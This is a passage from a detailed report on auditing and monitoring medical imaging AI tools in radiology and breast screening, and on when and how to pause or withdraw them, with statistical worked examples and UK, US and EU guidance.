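The department then needs a baseline, which it can get by running the tool in shadow mode, on real cases but with the output hidden from clinicians. It can then measure the tool's local flag rate, spread of scores and accuracy, and the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the same cases. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends adjusting the threshold to local data if necessary. Once clinicians see the output, the department can no longer be sure that the tool has not influenced the radiologists'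 reports.

Once the tool is live, the department collects the same figures again. The College groups them under people, process and product:

- "People" covers whether staff use the tool as intended.
- "Process" covers whether the tool receives every relevant examination and returns results promptly.
- "Product" covers whether it detects findings accurately.

In Grampian, a process failure kept the images of 29% of eligible women from reaching the tool. A daily count of results would have revealed it. In a clinic that screens 40 women a day, about 12 results would have been missing on the first day.

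The last step is to compare the new figures with the baseline and act on any change. The College advises departments to ask the vendor about the cause, discuss AI errors at the meetings where radiologists review mistakes, and report adverse incidents to the UK regulator themselves. It lets each department decide how often to audit, how many cases to include and where to set the alarm limits, in proportion to the clinical risk.

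### Auditing a pneumothorax tool

The College's sample audit is for a tool that looks for pneumothorax on chest X-rays. In the simple version, staff collect every X-ray the tool flagged over a set period and check each flag against the image and report. This gives the PPV but can't reveal missed cases, because staff don't check the unflagged X-rays. They also check whether emergency doctors had noted the pneumothorax before the radiology report arrived, since those doctors may have to act before then.

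The fuller version uses software to search the reports for pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares them with the tool's output. Ideally, expert radiologists then settle the disagreements. In shadow mode, this also gives the enhanced detection rate (EDR), which measures how many cases the tool could add:

EDR = additional true positives detected by AI / total confirmed pneumothorax cases

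Suppose radiologists report 37 pneumothoraces, and the experts confirm three more that only the tool flagged. The EDR is then 3/40, or 7.5%. The true share is probably a little lower, because the total excludes cases that both the radiologists and the tool missed.

The EDR also overstates the practical benefit, because radiologists may dismiss correct flags and the formula does not count false alarms. If the tool wrongly flagged 60 X-rays in the same period, radiologists would have to reject 20 false alarms for each extra pneumothorax detected.

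### How soon each signal shows a problem

The table lists the main signals and gives rough estimates of their delay in a programme that screens 10,000 women a year.

| Signal | Data needed | Delay | Other possible causes of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | the tool's output | days to weeks | different patients |
| Distribution of scores | the tool's output | days to weeks | different patients |
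| Disagreement with radiologists | signed reports | weeks to months | radiologists relying more, or less, on the tool |
| PPV | test results of flagged women | months | a change in how common cancer is |
| Sensitivity | a search for missed cancers | a year or more | cancers that are harder to see |
| Interval cancers | later diagnoses | up to the next screening round | a change in how fast cancers grow or how women seek care |

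The most important signals, such as a fall in sensitivity, take the longest to detect. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a programme that screens 10,000 women a year sees 60 cancers. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% misses about six of them, and one with a sensitivity of 80% misses about 12. That is a serious deterioration, but with numbers this small, two years would differ by this much by chance about one time in eight, even if sensitivity had not changed.

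A longer baseline helps, but not enough to detect a fall in sensitivity reliably. Suppose years of records had established that the tool's sensitivity was exactly 90%. The programme could investigate whenever the tool missed 11 or more cancers in a year, which would cause a false alarm in about 3% of years. It would still fail to notice a fall in sensitivity to 80% in about one year in three.

The programme also can't count missed cancers until they are diagnosed, and some will be diagnosed only as interval cancers. At the rate in MASAI's double-reading group, 10,000 women would have about 18 interval cancers. An increase to 24 could easily be due to chance.

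A change shows up much faster in the flag rate because every examination counts towards it. At a flag rate of 10%, the tool flags about 83 of the 833 women screened in a month, and the number would usually vary by chance between 66 and 100. If the rate rises to 15%, the tool flags about 125, so the change is obvious within a month.

A steady flag rate does not prove that the tool is safe. If the tool misses six more cancers in a year and nothing else changes, the number of women it flags falls from 1,000 to 994, which nobody would notice.

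The PPV depends heavily on the same false alarms. If 54 of 1,000 flagged women have cancer, the PPV is 5.4%. If the tool flags 1,500 women and finds the same 54 cancers, the PPV falls to 3.6%. But only four or five flagged women a month have cancer, and their test results take time, so a rise in false alarms would usually appear first in the flag rate.

#### Disagreement rising from 3% to 8%

The College gives an example in which the disagreement rate between the tool and radiologists on pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. It suggests that the department review those cases and watch the tool more closely, but it doesn't state how many cases each audit should include. If each has n cases, a standard test of the difference is

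z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two disagreement rates and p is their average. By convention, a z above 1.96 means that a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed.

With 100 cases per audit, disagreement rates of 3% and 8% correspond to three and eight disagreements, and z is 1.55. With 200 cases, they correspond to six and 16, and z is 2.19. An audit of 200 cases is barely enough, because counts vary by chance and it would detect a true rise from 3% to 8% only about 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the department would need about 325 cases in each audit.

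A department with only 100 cases could still sensibly investigate. Looking at eight X-rays takes little time and may reveal the cause, such as a new portable machine, sooner than another audit would.

### Measuring a change in the scores

The flag rate registers only scores that cross the threshold. To detect other changes, a department can compare the whole distribution of scores with its baseline. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

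JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here, pᵢ is the share of baseline scores in band i, qᵢ is the share in the new period, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table shows an invented example.

| Score | Baseline | This week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or below | 60% | 50% |
| above 20, up to 50 | 30% | 35% |
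| above 50 | 10% | 15% |

The divergence is 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but more than chance would usually produce in this programme. It screens about 192 women a week, and with that many scores and a large baseline, chance alone would push the divergence above 0.006 in only about one week in 20. In a clinic that screens 50 women a week, the corresponding limit would be about 0.022, so the same shift would be unremarkable. Each department therefore has to set its own limit, for example from the weekly variation it saw in shadow mode.

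*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) plots the weekly divergence for a triage tool on images from a single scanner. The divergence crossed its limit in week 7, one week after a software update. The fault was in the image preprocessing. An annual audit might have found the problem months later.

The divergence gives the size of a change but not its direction, so staff still have to look at the scores. In screening, it mostly reflects the scores of healthy women. If every woman with cancer received a score in the lowest band, at most 0.6% of all scores would change. The measure can pick up a scanner upgrade that alters every image, but it would probably miss a tool that had stopped detecting cancer.

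### Control charts

A department that tests for a change every week at the 5% level will get two or three false alarms a year. A control chart reduces this problem by combining evidence over time. One common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + w_t)

S_t is the total after examination t, and w_t is the amount that examination adds or subtracts. To detect a rise in the flag rate from 10% to 15%, the chart adds log(0.15/0.10), or 0.405, for each flagged examination. For each unflagged examination, it adds log(0.85/0.90), or −0.057, which lowers the total. Each amount is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at the 15% rate divided by its probability at the 10% rate.

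The total keeps falling back towards zero while the flag rate stays at 10%, but climbs if the rate rises to 15%. By a standard approximation, a chart with an alarm limit of 5 would detect that rise after about 340 examinations on average, or 12 days in the programme above, and would give a false alarm about once every 18 months. A lower limit would detect the rise sooner but would give more false alarms.

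*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a test of such charts on two commercial chest X-ray tools. Staff of Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform, co-wrote the paper. For each finding, the researchers used the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the tool was to report it, so that a run of older patients would not set off an alarm. One chart was set to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result, and another a halving. Each had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

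In 898 X-rays from one NHS trust, the charts signalled changes in four findings, including an increase in the central chest masses reported by one tool. All four signals may be false alarms, because the researchers ran many charts without correcting for the number. If the two tools covered 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, and about four would signal by chance.

The researchers also flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual, and most of these had real problems such as poor positioning. They had set the limit just above the 90th percentile of the images, so nearly a tenth would exceed it even if nothing had changed. To detect a change, a hospital would have to set the limit using baseline images and check whether a larger share of later images exceeded it.

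### Reports written with AI in view

Most audits judge a tool against radiologists' reports, because few patients have a biopsy or another definitive test. In shadow mode, radiologists write their reports without seeing the tool's output. Once the tool is live, they have usually seen it, so their reports are no longer an independent check. The audit counts a false alarm as a correct detection if the radiologist accepted it. If the tool misses a pneumothorax and the radiologist overlooks it as a result, the audit counts the miss as a correct negative.

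The table shows an invented example of 100 patients with a pneumothorax. Unaided radiologists report 90% of the cases the tool flags and 90% of those it doesn't. When they can see the flags, they report nearly all the flagged cases but only 60% of the others.

| | Shadow mode | Live | Live, after the tool gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Flagged and reported | 72 | 78 | 73 |
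| Not flagged but reported | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| Sensitivity measured against reports | 80% | 87% | 83% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 75% |

The tool seems to improve when it goes live, although only the radiologists' behaviour has changed. When its true sensitivity later falls to 75%, the sensitivity measured in the audit is still higher than it was in shadow mode.

This limits some of the College's advice. The College suggests that a department looking only for change over time may not need experts to establish the truth in every case if it uses the same method throughout. That is reasonable while radiologists' reliance on the tool stays constant, but risky for comparisons before and after a tool goes live, which the College includes among its examples.

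Reliance can also change gradually. In the FAMOS study, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' output in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at about 70% at one trust. At the other, the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The readers may have learned when to trust the tools, or they may have checked less carefully. The researchers say they cannot tell which because they had no independent reference standard.

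When a department checks a tool against radiologists' readings, it can keep the tool's output from influencing those readings by having a radiologist who has not seen the output read a sample of cases, or by having radiologists record an opinion before they see it. Biopsies and follow-up scans are even better checks, but a radiologist who follows the tool's advice may never order them for a patient the tool did not flag.

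When no radiologist reads the examinations a tool classes as normal, there are no reports to compare with the tool's results. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random selection of these examinations. This would take a lot of work in breast screening. In the programme above, about 9,000 unflagged examinations would include six cancers, so reading 1,000 at random would find fewer than one on average. Sampling more heavily from just below the threshold, where missed cancers are likely to be more common, would find more, but the analyst would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

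### The American practice parameter and the Assess-AI registry

The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that its council had approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). Under the parameter, every practice should have a governance group that oversees each tool from selection to retirement and includes at least one physician qualified to read the images without AI.

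The practice should keep an inventory with more detail than the UK regulations require. For each tool, it should include:

- the version, deployment date, intended purpose and instructions for use
- the results of local testing and later monitoring
- the rules that determine which examinations go to the tool, such as whether it accepts children's scans
- records of who has had training, and contacts at the practice and the vendor.

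The practice should agree on measures of acceptable performance, and local experts should then test the tool against them using the practice's own data. After deployment, the practice should track performance and periodically review any complications or adverse events that may involve AI. It may also monitor how often radiologists override the tool, to identify tools that perform badly or radiologists who need more training.

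The preamble states that these recommendations are not inflexible rules or a legal standard of care. The parameter sets no numerical limits, so a practice could follow it and still choose an audit too small to detect a serious fall in sensitivity. The College's announcement mentions "stop rules", but the parameter does not contain any.

Practices can monitor an AI tool through Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry. A participating hospital submits the tool's results and the matching radiology reports, with patients' identities removed. Commercial large language models extract the findings from each report, according to the College's guide for participants. The registry then calculates how often the tool and the report agree. Hospitals can compare their results with national figures for the same type of tool and use their own systems to investigate disagreements. The registry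 covers 12 uses, including detecting bleeding in the brain, pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax.

The national comparison is the registry's main advantage. If agreement falls at one hospital but not at others with the same tool, the cause is probably local. If it falls everywhere after a vendor's update, the update is probably the cause. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess* page, the registry also records scanners, protocols and software versions. These records help link a fall in agreement to an upgrade.

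But the registry measures agreement with reports, and many of those reports will come from radiologists who have seen the tool's output. The language models can also misread a report. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine language-model agents to look for bleeding in the brain in the conclusions of 29,766 head CT reports, to assess a triage tool. The best models had an AUC of only 0.78. That result may not apply to the registry's own models, but any hospital that relies on such labels should check a sample by hand. A new version of the language model could also change the agreement rate even if the imaging tool stays the same.

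AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026) reports that the College is working on better reference standards by connecting the registry to electronic health records. The records could supply later diagnoses, which are stronger evidence than the original report.

### European guidance and current practice

In the European Union, the manufacturer has the main legal responsibility for tracking a device's safety after sale. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 recommendations from the European Society of Radiology. The society wants vendors to review performance every 6 to 12 months, present the results to hospitals, and show the tool's original accuracy with its margin of error. Without that margin, a hospital can't tell whether lower accuracy at its own site is surprising.

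They also advise hospitals to collect data through a semi-automated system instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer it. Voluntary feedback can be very misleading. Suppose a tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists press a feedback button for half of its errors but only 5% of its correct results. They would record 25 errors and about 48 correct results, so the tool would seem to be wrong about a third of the time.

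Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will also require hospitals to monitor the output of these tools, report incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Deleting data too soon can prevent later analysis. The FAMOS researchers could not analyse the second trust's images or scores because their platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before they had extracted that trust's data.

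Few departments seem to monitor their tools systematically. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States with experience of AI or an interest in it. Ten were not monitoring any tools, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. The most common method among the 16 was manually comparing the tool's results with reports, often only as part of an initial evaluation. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

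The interviews date from 2024, and practice may have improved since, but more recent evidence also shows gaps. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* covers eight English radiotherapy departments, six of which used AI to outline organs before treatment. Only two reported any audit after adopting it. An NHS programme for chest imaging AI required hospitals to report measures of benefit at the start and every six months. Many struggled to do this because the data were spread across systems that couldn't easily export them, according to *Early NHS rollout of chest AI reveals complex slow progress*.

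The radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed most often cited a lack of time and resources as the obstacle to monitoring, and one had done the work unpaid. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* adds that audits have no standard definitions and that few hospitals outside academic centres have the statistical expertise. A department with little time could start by tracking the flag rate and the share of examinations that receive a result, since neither requires rereading images.

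## When to stop using a tool

Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results. If a tool starts flagging twice as many mammograms, the department can disregard its output on individual images, stop sending it images from one machine, or switch it off temporarily or permanently. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing a system whose performance has declined, depending on the risk.

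It helps to set the conditions for each step before a problem appears. Afterwards, the people who chose the tool have a reason to explain the problem away, and those who never liked the tool may treat an ordinary bad week as proof that it has failed.

### Four decisions

The table shows one workable way to divide these decisions. Professional guidance supports parts of it, but no professional body prescribes it in this form.

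| Decision | Typical trigger | Who decides | How fast | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the output aside for one case | The output conflicts with the image, or the tool analysed the wrong scan | The radiologist reading the case | At once | An unaided reading, with a colleague's opinion if in doubt |
| Exclude a scanner or patient group | Only that group shows the fault, or the tool was not designed for it | The person responsible for monitoring | The same day | Ordinary reading for that group |
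| Pause the tool | The fault affects everyone, or nobody knows the cause | The person responsible for monitoring, or a deputy | The same day | The reading arrangement from before the tool |
| Withdraw the tool | Nobody can repair the fault, or the benefit is too small | The governance group | Weeks, usually after a pause | Permanent extra staff or another tool |

#### One case

Every tool makes some mistakes, so a single rejected output is only weak evidence of a faulty tool, while a pattern of rejections is stronger evidence. At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, radiologist Hugh Harvey said that if everyone in a department consistently disagrees with the AI, the problem is the AI, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be that radiologist (Carey, 2026, *ECR*).

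Some audience members worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them, which fits the experiments with mock jurors. Sergey Morozov, who led part of the session, added that someone has to check the rejected findings.

Radiologists can set aside only the output they see. If a department's tool reports normal mammograms without a human reader, the department has to rely on the other three decisions.

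#### One scanner or patient group

Excluding a group of patients keeps the tool's benefit for everyone else. In the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case of the child with a brain bleed, the department did this by restricting its triage tool to adults. If a tool reads images from one mammography machine badly, a hospital could likewise exclude that machine's images.

The exclusion should stop the images from reaching the tool, or at least hide its output. If the department only tells radiologists to ignore the tool's marks on scans from one machine, the marks will still influence them. The screen should also label these scans "not assessed".

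If a department tests ten scanners at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look faulty even if none is. Excluding a scanner for a few weeks does little harm, so the department can do so on weak evidence, but it needs stronger evidence to make the exclusion permanent.

#### The whole tool

The department should pause the tool when a fault affects all examinations, or when the department can't rule that out. One person should be able to order the pause, because a governance group that meets monthly could take weeks to respond. Restarting is less urgent, so the group can make that decision.

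Everyone who relied on the tool has to know that it is off. Otherwise staff may wait for a flag that never comes, as the radiographer did in the College's scenario. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for introducing AI tools in radiology, proposes planning for both the launch and surveillance after deployment. That planning should also cover the hours when the tool is off.

The department can keep the tool running in shadow mode during the pause to collect data for finding the cause and testing the repair.

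A pause protects future patients but does not help those whose images the faulty tool has already processed. If radiologists read every image even with the tool in use, the department may only need to recheck a sample. If they skipped some readings because of the tool, they should do all the readings skipped since it was last known to work.

#### For good

A department can stop using a tool even if it hasn't malfunctioned. The stroke tool that Scaringi and colleagues studied worked much as advertised, but a department could reasonably decide that its false alarms took up too much attention.

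The American College of Radiology says in its practice parameter that governance group members should be impartial and the clinician who proposes a tool should not belong to the group. This matters even more when withdrawing a tool than when buying one, because that clinician may be reluctant to admit that the tool has failed. Morozov argues that the group needs the power to decommission tools as well as to review reports about them.

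The hospital should keep the tool's results and version history after it stops using the tool. Some missed cancers will be discovered only years later, and investigators will need to know what the tool reported.

### No professional body sets the numbers

The Royal College of Radiologists says a department might monitor a tool more closely, do extra sampling or temporarily suspend the tool if it disagrees with radiologists more often or its sensitivity falls. The college leaves the thresholds to each department. In its example, disagreement rises from 3% to 8% without leading to a pause.

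The American parameter makes the governance group responsible for retiring ("sunsetting") tools, but it contains no procedure for pausing them and no numerical limits. A practice could stop using a tool when its performance falls below the levels agreed on for local testing, with some allowance for chance. Passing that test two years ago is a poor reason to keep a tool that would fail it today.

A single national threshold for stopping use would not suit every tool, because a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% matters more for a tool that removes readings than for one that only reorders the worklist. But the Colleges could set a threshold for each type of use, or at least publish worked examples for departments without a statistician.

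### Limits fixed before a trial

The Swedish MASAI trial had a limit of this kind. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the safety check. Before the trial, the programme was finding about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers were concerned that this rate would fall in the AI group, where most mammograms would have one reader instead of two. They planned to check the group's rate once 80,000 women had enrolled in the trial, and could halt the trial if the rate was 3 per 1,000 or lower.

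Enrolment reached that number in late July 2022. The researchers allowed about six weeks for readings and further tests, extracted the data on 12 September and had a preliminary result about a week later. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 6.9), so the trial continued.

This was a real stopping condition, but it was lenient and was checked late. About three-quarters of the women who eventually took part had already enrolled by the time of the check. At a detection rate of 3 per 1,000, radiologists would have found about 120 cancers among the 40,000 women in the AI group, instead of the expected 200.

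A smaller check could have caught such a large fall much sooner. Among the first 10,000 women in the AI group, the researchers would have expected to find 50 cancers at the usual rate and 30 at the worst-case rate. A rule to stop the trial at 35 or fewer would have caught the worst case about 84% of the time, with about a 2% chance of stopping the trial if nothing was wrong. Repeating the check would raise the risk of a false alarm, so each check would need a stricter limit.

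The limit would also have allowed a smaller but still serious fall. The AI group would have passed with 4 cancers found per 1,000, a fifth fewer than expected.

Lång and colleagues also had a quicker signal, the overall recall rate. They monitored it throughout the trial to make sure it did not drop below the earlier average of 2.1%, because fewer recalls could mean fewer cancers found. If "overall" covered both groups, a drop in the AI group alone would have looked half as large.

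#### The UK trial

EDITH is a large UK trial of AI in breast screening. The University of Warwick's *Warwick Professor to lead cutting-edge trial using AI to catch breast cancer* gives its size as nearly 700,000 women. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 at about 30 centres, with enrolment planned from May 2026 to November 2028. The trial randomly assigns each clinic day to ordinary double reading, to AI in place of the second reader, or to AI that decides whether one or two people read the mammogram.

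The EDITH researchers will accept at most two additional recalls per 1,000 women in each AI group, or about 440 in a group of 220,000. This limit is for judging the final results. The registry entry contains no rule for stopping the trial early, but EDITH may well have one, since trials often put such rules in the full protocol or leave them to an independent monitoring committee.

In the trial, two people read any mammogram that the AI can't read, for example because of breast implants. The researchers plan to develop a method for monitoring AI if the UK introduces it nationally, which could provide some of the limits that departments now have to set themselves.

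### A pause, a repair and a restart

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, published in a Radiological Society of North America journal, gives the example of a triage tool whose scores shifted after a software update, and also describes how staff responded.

| Week | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Software update |
| 7 | Divergence crosses the limit, and staff begin looking for the cause |
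| 8 | Staff partly reverse the change and pause the tool while they correct errors in image preprocessing |
| 10 | Divergence is back to normal, after a retest and restart |

The example is a graph caption that gives no hospital, product or number of scans. The case may be real or only an illustration, so it shows how a pause can work but not how often one succeeds.

The paper recommends investigating whether a fault is in the tool, the data or the connections between systems. In the example, preprocessing caused the fault, so retraining the network would have been the wrong repair. The staff could also reverse part of the change, but a hospital that can't undo a scanner update would have to exclude the scanner or wait for a new threshold.

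The retest has to show that the tool finds disease as well as before, because a normal divergence does not prove this. The caption gives no details of the retest.

### Legal duties to suspend and report

The EU's AI Act will write two of the four decisions into law. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them disregard an output, choose not to use the system in a particular case, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. Most diagnostic imaging software is high-risk under the Act because it needs independent certification as a medical device.

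Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a hospital has reason to think that a tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay.

Under EU product law, a product presents a risk if its potential for harm exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. An occasional error does not meet this test. A tool sold with a sensitivity of 90% will miss one cancer in ten, so a single miss is no reason to suspend it, though a fall in sensitivity to 70% might be. The Act gives no figure, so a hospital could more easily show when it had reason to act if it set its own written limits.

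These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices.

Until then, device law applies and puts the main duties on manufacturers. *Post Market Surveillance for AI in Medical Imaging* points out that the EU's device rules were not written for adaptive algorithms. If a tool changes during a pause, the hospital may resume with a version it has not tested.

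#### Reporting incidents

In the UK, departments can report adverse incidents through the regulator's Yellow Card scheme. The Royal College of Radiologists' definition covers events that injured or nearly injured someone, and events that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The delayed scan in the College's scenario would therefore count even if the child recovered fully.

US rules are narrower. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but reporting malfunctions that harmed nobody is voluntary.

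A useful report includes the software version, the device identifier and the error logs. Staff should save these before anyone repairs the tool, because the repair may overwrite them. The College also keeps a register of AI tools in use, which a department can use to find and warn other hospitals that have the same tool.

Few incidents reach the regulators. Harvey said published safety data make radiology AI look "incredibly safe", although radiologists who use it may see discrepancies in up to 5–10% of reports, most of them harmless. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low, so incident reports alone are unlikely to reveal a tool's errors. Harvey wants all discrepancies reported and collected. A department that reads 1,000 scans a week with AI might then have to report 50 to 100 discrepancies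 each week, which is realistic only if radiologists can report each one with a single click in the PACS.

Regulators publish recalls in searchable databases, but a tool with no recalls may be safe or may have faults that nobody has reported. In the United States, a recall can also mean a correction, such as a software patch, so a department does not always have to stop using a recalled tool. A department that receives a recall notice should check whether it has the affected version and pause the tool if it can't tell.

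### What a stop costs

If a tool reduces the number of readings by a share r, going back to full reading increases the workload by

r / (1 − r)

In MASAI, AI cut readings by 44% (r = 0.44), so pausing it would leave radiologists with 79% more readings than they did with AI. The increase grows quickly with r, and would be 175% for the Spanish programme that cut workload by 63.6%. Pausing a tool that only marks images or reorders the worklist adds no readings, though urgent patients may wait longer.

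Stopping the tool would add fewer hours of reading than the percentages might suggest. In the MASAI safety analysis, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, the difference is about 740 hours over 15 months, or 11 hours a week. A large screening unit could probably cover that with overtime for a month. It would struggle if it had used the time saved to cut posts, or if its radiologists had lost practice at reading without AI.

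Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a week. It needs 2,000 readings for double reading and 1,100 with AI triage, and it has kept enough staff for 1,300. Each week of a pause leaves 700 readings undone. After the restart, the service has capacity for 200 extra readings a week. If D is the number of readings needed without the tool, A the number needed with it and C the staff's capacity, the time needed to clear the backlog is

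length of the pause × (D − C) / (C − A)

Here, clearing the backlog takes 3.5 times as long as the pause, so a four-week pause would create a backlog of 2,800 readings that takes another 14 weeks to clear.

The service can reduce the harm by giving every woman one prompt reading and doing the missing second readings later. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, about one of the 2,800 women with a late second reading would be diagnosed late. Some women would be told they were clear and then recalled, unless the service held back their results.

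The service has to weigh the disadvantages of pausing the tool against the harm from leaving it on, which depends on the fault. A tool that flags too many women mainly causes extra work and unnecessary tests, while one that flags too few means more women with cancer don't have their images checked by a second reader. A sudden fall in flags is therefore a more urgent reason to pause the tool than a rise of the same size.

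Stopping the tool for only the affected images adds far fewer readings than stopping it entirely. If a faulty mammography machine takes a quarter of the images, excluding that machine from AI triage would raise the number of readings by about 20%, compared with 79% for a full stop.

### A worked plan for one screening tool

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women a year, about 40 a day or 192 a week, on four mammography machines. The tool sends the 10% of examinations with the highest scores to two readers and the rest to one. All the limits in the table are illustrative, but the expected share of examinations without a result (0.8%) and the expected detection rate (5 per 1,000) come from MASAI.

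| Signal | Expected | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result attached to the wrong patient | None | 1 | Pause at once |
| Examinations without a result | One every three days | 3 in a day | Two people read them, and IT staff look for the fault that day |
| Software update on a machine | – | Any | Exclude the machine until it passes a check |
| High scores from one machine in four weeks | 19 of 192 | 7 or fewer, or 32 or more | Exclude the machine |
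| High scores from all machines in one week | 19 of 192 | 7 or fewer, or 32 or more | Pause, unless one machine explains the change |
| Cancers found in 10,000 women | 50 | 35 or fewer | Pause, and review both the tool and the readers |

The reasons to stop using a tool include a result attached to the wrong patient, because this should never happen and the same error could affect many other women. A single missed cancer is not on the list, since even a good tool misses some.

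With these limits, the weekly check on all machines would give a false alarm about once in five years. It would detect a change as large as Grampian's in the first full week. Smaller changes would take longer. If the share of high scores fell from 10% to 5%, the count would cross the lower limit in only about one week in four, so the programme would typically take a month to notice.

The limit on cancers found is a last resort. It takes a year of data and would miss a fall in detection from 5 to 4 cancers per 1,000 about three times in four.

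The person responsible for monitoring can exclude a machine or pause the tool without asking anyone. During a pause, two people read every mammogram, which adds about 173 readings (three and a half hours of work) a week. The programme agrees in advance which radiologists will do the extra readings. If they can't keep up, every woman still gets one reading on time, and the second follows later.

The governance group allows a restart only when staff have found the cause and the tool has passed two tests. In the first, the tool scores a fixed set of old mammograms with known outcomes, which shows whether the tool itself has changed. These images predate any machine update, so they can't show whether the tool works on images taken after one. In the second test, the tool runs in shadow mode on the next 192 examinations from each affected machine, and the number of high scores must stay within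 the limits.

If a machine update means that the tool needs a new threshold, the programme will not be able to collect enough cases quickly by itself. It finds about 12 cancers a year on each machine, so collecting the 35 extra cases that the developer needed in Grampian would take almost three years. The vendor would have to obtain cases from other hospitals with the same machine and software, and the updated machine would stay excluded until it did.

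The group considers withdrawing the tool if a fault causes two pauses in a year or has not been fixed after three months. Both limits are illustrative.

The programme also switches the tool off for one planned day every three months. This adds about 36 readings, or less than an hour's work. The shutdown tests whether staff know what to do without the tool, and it gives the next audit a few reports by radiologists who had not seen the tool's output.
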